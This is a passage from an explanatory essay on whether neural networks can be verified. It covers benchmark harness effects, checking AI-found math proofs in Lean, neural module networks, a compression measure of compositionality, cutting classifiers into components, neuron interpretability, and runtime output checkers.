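The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning state between requests. The second setup also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have blamed the network for losses caused by how the software handled its memory.

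The processes behind the proofs also differed. Smithsonian magazine reports that a group of agents produced OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said that most results in the October collection came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so people probably did not guide most of those proofs step by step. But one prompt can start a long process in which an agent tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again, and the published proof contains only the approach that worked.

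Researchers would have to vary these contributions one at a time to separate them. OpenAI did part of this after one of its models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company reran its models on the problem with different amounts of computation and measured how often they succeeded. Similar success rates for the October results, with and without tools or a proof checker, would show how much the models depend on each.

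### A single unchecked chain

The FrontierMath score suggests that a chain can be very reliable without a proof checker. If a typical problem took 100 essential steps, a 97.6% success rate would mean that at most about one step in 4,000 had an error that was never corrected. The calculation can't distinguish a model that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes many and corrects them. It also assumes that a correct final answer came from correct reasoning, though a model can sometimes reach the right number by a faulty argument.

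Open problems are a harder test, because there is no known answer to compare with the model's. Lean has checked only some of the proofs in the October collection, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." To measure how reliable the model's long arguments are before anyone checks them, researchers could take a random sample of the unchecked proofs, translate each into Lean, and count how many hold up, need small repairs or fail. Starting with the proofs that already have Lean versions would overstate reliability, because a proof with a serious error would never have got one.

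## Does compositional behaviour give parts that can be verified?

If a network handles new combinations by combining parts, an engineer might be able to find those parts, verify each one, and use a composition rule to derive guarantees for the whole network. Progress in the dispute over whether networks can reason compositionally would then help settle the dispute over guarantees. But a network might handle new combinations well without combining parts. Even if it does combine parts, they may be impossible to separate, or nobody may be able to state what each one is guaranteed to do.

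Designers can try to get separable parts by building the network out of modules from the start.

### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers each question with a network assembled for that question from small trainable modules. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested whether such networks handle new combinations better than undivided ones. Their pictures contain five scattered letters or digits, and the questions ask, for example, whether there is an A to the left of a B. Both characters always appear in the picture, so the answer depends on their positions. The 36 characters and four relations give 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest test, the networks trained on 144 questions, in which each first character was paired with only one second character, and were tested on the other 4,896.

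The researchers connected three modules of the same kind in different ways. In the tree, one module looked for the first character in the picture, another looked for the second, and the third compared the results. In the chain, only the first module received the picture, and each module passed its output to the next. The tree answered nearly all the new questions correctly. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when trained on every question.

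Both networks are modular, so modularity alone doesn't explain the tree's success. The researchers knew which layout suited the task because they had designed the task. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, a 2021 follow-up, points out that comparisons with undivided networks are indirect because the module networks receive the best layout in advance.

Bahdanau and colleagues then made the choice between the tree and the chain part of training. The outcome depended heavily on the network's initial probability of using the tree. The table shows the error rates for two types of module on new questions in the hardest version.

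| Initial probability of the tree | "Residual" modules | "Find" modules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 48% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Even 10% would be a lucky start on a harder task, where the number of possible layouts grows exponentially.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree, but the networks learned which words each module would read. The average error rate was 27%, probably because if A always comes with B in training, the module that should look for B can read the word "A" instead without making a mistake. When each character had two partners, this shortcut no longer worked, and nine out of ten networks were almost perfect on new pairs.

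Some undivided networks learned a good division without help. A general-purpose design called MAC got 14% of the new questions wrong on average, but three of its 15 runs had error rates of about 0.5%. In the successful runs, one unit had learned to concentrate on the first character and another on the second.

### When modules share or swap jobs

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks to find out whether modules take on separate jobs. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as there were rules. In the simplest tasks, the network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the label c of a rule, and should output

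α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. Ideally, each module would learn one rule.

When the researchers assigned every rule its own module, the network usually beat the alternatives, especially when there were many rules. When modular networks had to learn the assignment in training, they were only slightly better than undivided ones, and with few rules the undivided networks did about as well or better. Often some modules "collapsed". In one network, for example, one module was never active and another handled two rules.

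One of Mittal and colleagues' measures of collapse is

1 − R × (the least-used module's share of the activity),

where R is the number of modules. The result is 0 if all the modules are equally active and 1 if one of them never is. But a network in which every module contributes equally to every rule also scores 0, so they measured separately how close each network came to having one module per rule. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew, even when only the rule's label determined which module to use.

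If a module computes a single rule, the obvious specification to verify it against is the rule's formula. If it handles two rules, the specification must also cover when each applies, which depends on how the rest of the network uses the module. The modules a designer defines may therefore not be the parts an engineer would want to verify.

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) explains mathematically why training misses the right division. Each object in its data has features such as size, shape and colour, and a tag that no other object shares. A network can fit the data either by working out the correct output from the features or by memorising it from the tag. Three features with two values each give eight possible objects. A network that relies on tags has to see all eight, but one that relies on features can learn from three suitable examples,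 and four random ones are enough 91% of the time.

They show that undivided networks trained in the usual way never learn to rely on the features alone for any dataset of this kind, although such a solution exists. Modular networks can learn it, but only if the modules are divided exactly as the data is. The mathematics covers only linear networks, which just add and scale their inputs, but a test with an image network that read handwritten numbers from 0 to 999 supported the conclusions.

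Redhardt and colleagues' networks had no built-in modules, but they succeeded at new combinations after training on enough varied tasks. Built-in modules are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compositional behaviour.

More recent work looks for training methods that encourage specialisation. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's connections into clusters lowers its accuracy and doesn't give the clusters meaningful roles. If groups of neurons compete for inputs instead, they come to specialise in different classes of input, and the network loses little accuracy.

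Neurons' activity can also specialise before their connections do. In experiments with recurrent networks, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) found a robust division in half of the trials. In those trials, activity divided within about 300 training steps, and the connections followed more gradually. Early in training, an engineer looking only at the connections would have missed the division.

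### Behaviour and representations

Vegner and colleagues say that a network shows behavioural systematicity when it passes a good test of new combinations. They distinguish this from representational systematicity, which means that the network's internal states are built from reusable parts that it combines by rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most tests measure only behaviour.

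Psychologists have met the same problem in research on animals. In one task, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and then has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals solved the task by responding to how varied each set of items was, so success alone doesn't show that an animal understands "same" and "different".

Failure can be misleading too, because a network may have systematic representations without using them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tasks built from hidden variables. The researchers could read these variables from the transformer's activity, yet it failed on unfamiliar combinations of them. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received the variables explicitly.

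Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan until it was excellent at predicting the next turn. But the map implied by its predictions included streets that don't exist, and far fewer of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to make detours. An engineer trying to prove that its routes were always valid would have no correct map inside the network to start from.

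Vegner and colleagues find mixed evidence about transformers. Researchers have extracted components called function vectors from language models and reused them in other contexts with predictable results. Others have found "binding vectors" that large enough models use to keep track of entities. But a network doesn't necessarily use all the information that researchers can read from its activity, which sometimes includes random noise in the data. Changing the network's internal states is a better test of what it uses.

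### Compositionality as compression

Frege's principle doesn't provide a measure of how compositional a network's internal states are. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) propose measuring this by how well the states can be compressed. They use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs given data.

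Let Z be a table of a network's internal states for many inputs. They assume that the shortest program for Z writes a "sentence" of symbols for each state, uses a function f to turn the sentences into states, and then corrects any errors. If W stands for the sentences, the compositionality of Z is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z given W).

The denominator is the combined length of f and the corrections, which the program still needs once it has the sentences. Suppose the whole program takes 1,000 bits. If the sentences take up 900 of them, C(Z) is 1,000/100 = 10. If they take up only 100, C(Z) is 1,000/900, or about 1.1.

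The score is high when a simple f turns the sentences into a rich variety of states. For example, a vocabulary of ten words allows 10,000 four-word sentences. If each word contributes its own piece of the state, f needs only ten entries and an instruction to join the pieces, but if every sentence has an arbitrary meaning, like an idiom, f needs a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 sentences.

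This definition also relates modularity to compositionality. If f reuses a few modules, the program defines each only once, so f is short and C(Z) is high. Elmoznino and colleagues confirmed this with states generated from artificial grammars, which became less compositional as the number of separate grammatical rules rose. But the modules belong to f, which describes how symbols correspond to states. The network's weights may not divide in the same way, so an engineer might be able to describe the network's states in parts without being able to remove or replace those parts.

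Elmoznino and colleagues estimated a simpler version of C(Z) for cases in which the sentences are already known. They did not estimate C(Z) for the internal states of a real network, and nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. In one test, two networks developed signals for communicating about objects. With ordinary training, the signals scored 1, the lowest possible value, which means the link between signals and objects was arbitrary. The score rose when the researchers repeatedly reset the networks and trained them on the previous generation's signals.

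Even a high score would not guarantee that a description is accurate for every state. The measure adds up the corrections for all the states, so a description can be short overall and still be badly wrong about a few, which could be the ones that matter for safety.

### Cutting a trained classifier into parts

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, test whether an ordinary trained network can be cut into meaningful parts. They start with a classifier and make one component for each category. Each component is a copy of the network with some units removed, and it gives a score for its own category. The reassembled classifier chooses the category with the highest score.

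The reassembled classifier must agree with the original near its decision boundaries, where a small change in the input can change the answer. The researchers checked this on the 20% of test inputs for which the original's top two scores were closest, and allowed disagreement on at most 10% of them. The components must also differ from each other, so any two can share at most 50% of the units they use between them. Each component must be at least 30% smaller than the original network.

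The first condition is stricter than comparing overall accuracy, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many borderline inputs. The second condition rules out a trivial solution in which every component is a copy of the whole network.

The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained a program to choose which half of the units to keep in each component. The table shows results for BERT-small, a small language transformer, on two tasks.

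| | DBPedia-14 (14 categories) | AG News (4 categories) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on close calls | 5.2% | 21% | |
| Disagreement with a margin for sampling error | 6.4% | 25% | At most 10% |
| Largest overlap between two components | 36% | 40% | At most 50% |
| Smallest reduction in size | 50% | 50% | At least 30% |

According to the abstract, language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries, but only one of these two tasks met the requirement. The image classifiers ResNet-34 and DeiT-small both failed on a standard set of small images. Their components were distinct enough, but their outputs differed from the original's too often, although the paper doesn't give the rates.

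Other ways of removing units show why both conditions are necessary. One method's components disagreed with the original on only 1% of the close calls in DBPedia-14, but they overlapped by as much as 99%, so they were almost the same network. Another method's components disagreed on 35% of the close calls and still overlapped by as much as 87%.

Low overlap between the components doesn't show that they have separate functions. Two halves chosen at random from a large set of units share about a quarter of the units and together cover about three quarters, so their overlap is about 33%. The largest overlap for DBPedia-14 was 36%, so its components were roughly as distinct as random halves. The better evidence is that the components preserved the original's answers.

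Lee and colleagues suggest that language transformers store information about each category in separate places, while image networks spread it across features that many categories share. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one language model and two image models. A better method might also find suitable parts in the image networks, so the failures don't prove that there are none.

### From components to guarantees

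The agreement condition applies to the reassembled classifier, not to each component. On DBPedia-14, the worst component disagreed with the original on 51% of its close calls, while the best disagreed on under 2%. The reassembled classifier still passed because the other components' scores can make up for one component's errors. An engineer therefore can't assume that each component faithfully describes how the original handles one category.

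Choosing the category with the highest score does allow a different kind of guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that, for some range of inputs, one component always scores above 3 and all the others always score below 2. The reassembled classifier must then choose the first component's category for every input in that range. Each proof covers only one component, which is half the size of the original network.

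This guarantee doesn't cover the original classifier, which may give a different answer. A developer could deploy the reassembled classifier instead, but would then have to run 14 components rather than one network. Lee and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether verifying the components separately would save time.

### What does a single neuron do?

Researchers in interpretability, which studies how networks work internally, have looked for smaller parts. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons aren't a natural unit for people to understand, because many of them respond to unrelated things. In one image network, for example, a single neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to express the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret.

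More recently, however, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one part of a language model's layers describe its computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. They used this finding to trace a model's computation through individual neurons.

A network can have separate parts even when its neurons have mixed roles. Suppose one neuron's activity is u + v and another's is u − v, where u and v belong to two unrelated tasks. Half the sum of their activities is u, and half the difference is v. Removing either neuron damages both tasks, but removing only the sum damages the first task and leaves the second intact. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for parts of this kind, then tests them by removing them and measuring the damage to the intended function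 and to the others.

A part can be readable without having a contract. A label such as "responds to French text" describes what a neuron usually does. A contract would have to specify how active the neuron can be for every permitted input, including untested ones, and limit the effects of any minor roles the label omits. The next layer also receives only a number, without the label. In the captioning system, the detector produced readable words, but the caption depended on what the later models did with a score of 0.57 for "blender".

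CoVeNN's internal contracts have the opposite weakness, since they give exact, proven limits on neurons that people may be unable to interpret. Readable neurons could still make verification easier by suggesting where to cut a network or which properties to try to prove. For example, if a neuron seems to detect stop signs, an engineer could use a verifier to check whether the neuron's activity stays above some level for every small change to a given picture. That contract would cover only one picture and its small variations, and someone would still need a rule that connects it to the car's behaviour.

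### Checking the proof instead of the network

For some tasks, a program can check the network's output, so nobody has to verify the network itself. Theorem provers such as Lean do this for mathematics. Lean works out what a proof establishes from what its parts establish. If one part proves that A implies I, and another proves that I implies G, Lean accepts the two together as a proof that A implies G. This has the same form as the sequential rule for contracts, with statements in place of components.

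The correctness of a formal proof is compositional and doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. A network could have found it by careful reasoning, by matching fragments of old proofs or by luck. This is why mathematicians could rely on the formally checked proofs of 2026 without understanding how the model had found them. Compositional ability still affects how often a model succeeds, since a model that can't combine lemmas will seldom produce a long proof, but it doesn't affect whether an accepted proof is correct.

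People who rely on the result still have to trust Lean's small core program and the axioms. They also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order but not to contain the original items. A program that always outputs an empty list provably meets that specification.

A checker also provides only a safety property in the technical sense. It prevents wrong proofs from being accepted, but it can't ensure that an agent ever finds a correct one. It also doesn't limit what the agent does while searching, so an agent with internet access would still need restrictions on its tools.

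How much a checker can establish depends on the task:

| Task | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Every step and how the steps combine | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Write a sorting program | A proof that it always meets its specification | Anything the specification omits, such as speed |
| Plan deliveries | Whether the plan meets the time and cost limits | Whether the travel times and prices are right |
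| Summarise a report | Length and the accuracy of quotations | Whether the summary is fair and complete |
| Recommend a treatment | Whether the dose is within set limits | Whether the diagnosis is right |

Even for tasks with exact answers, one answer may be much easier to check than another. A route from a confidential database to a public website is easy to confirm by following its links. Confirming that no such route exists requires an argument about the whole network, so a model would have to supply a proof as well as an answer.

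The same approach can work for machines when the contract limits each output. The proof about the car in the crosswind requires the network's correction to stay close to a target, which a simple formula gives from the last two sensor readings. A few lines of ordinary software could check the correction at every step and replace it with the target if it is too far off. The car would then stay on the road with any network, under the same assumptions about the wind and the sensor. Verifying the network in advance would be unnecessary, though it would show that the software never needs to replace a correction.

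This works because the formula immediately provides both a test and a safe alternative. No such formula exists for a good caption, a fair summary or a correct diagnosis. A developer can use a second language model to judge these outputs, but that model is also a learned component without a contract.
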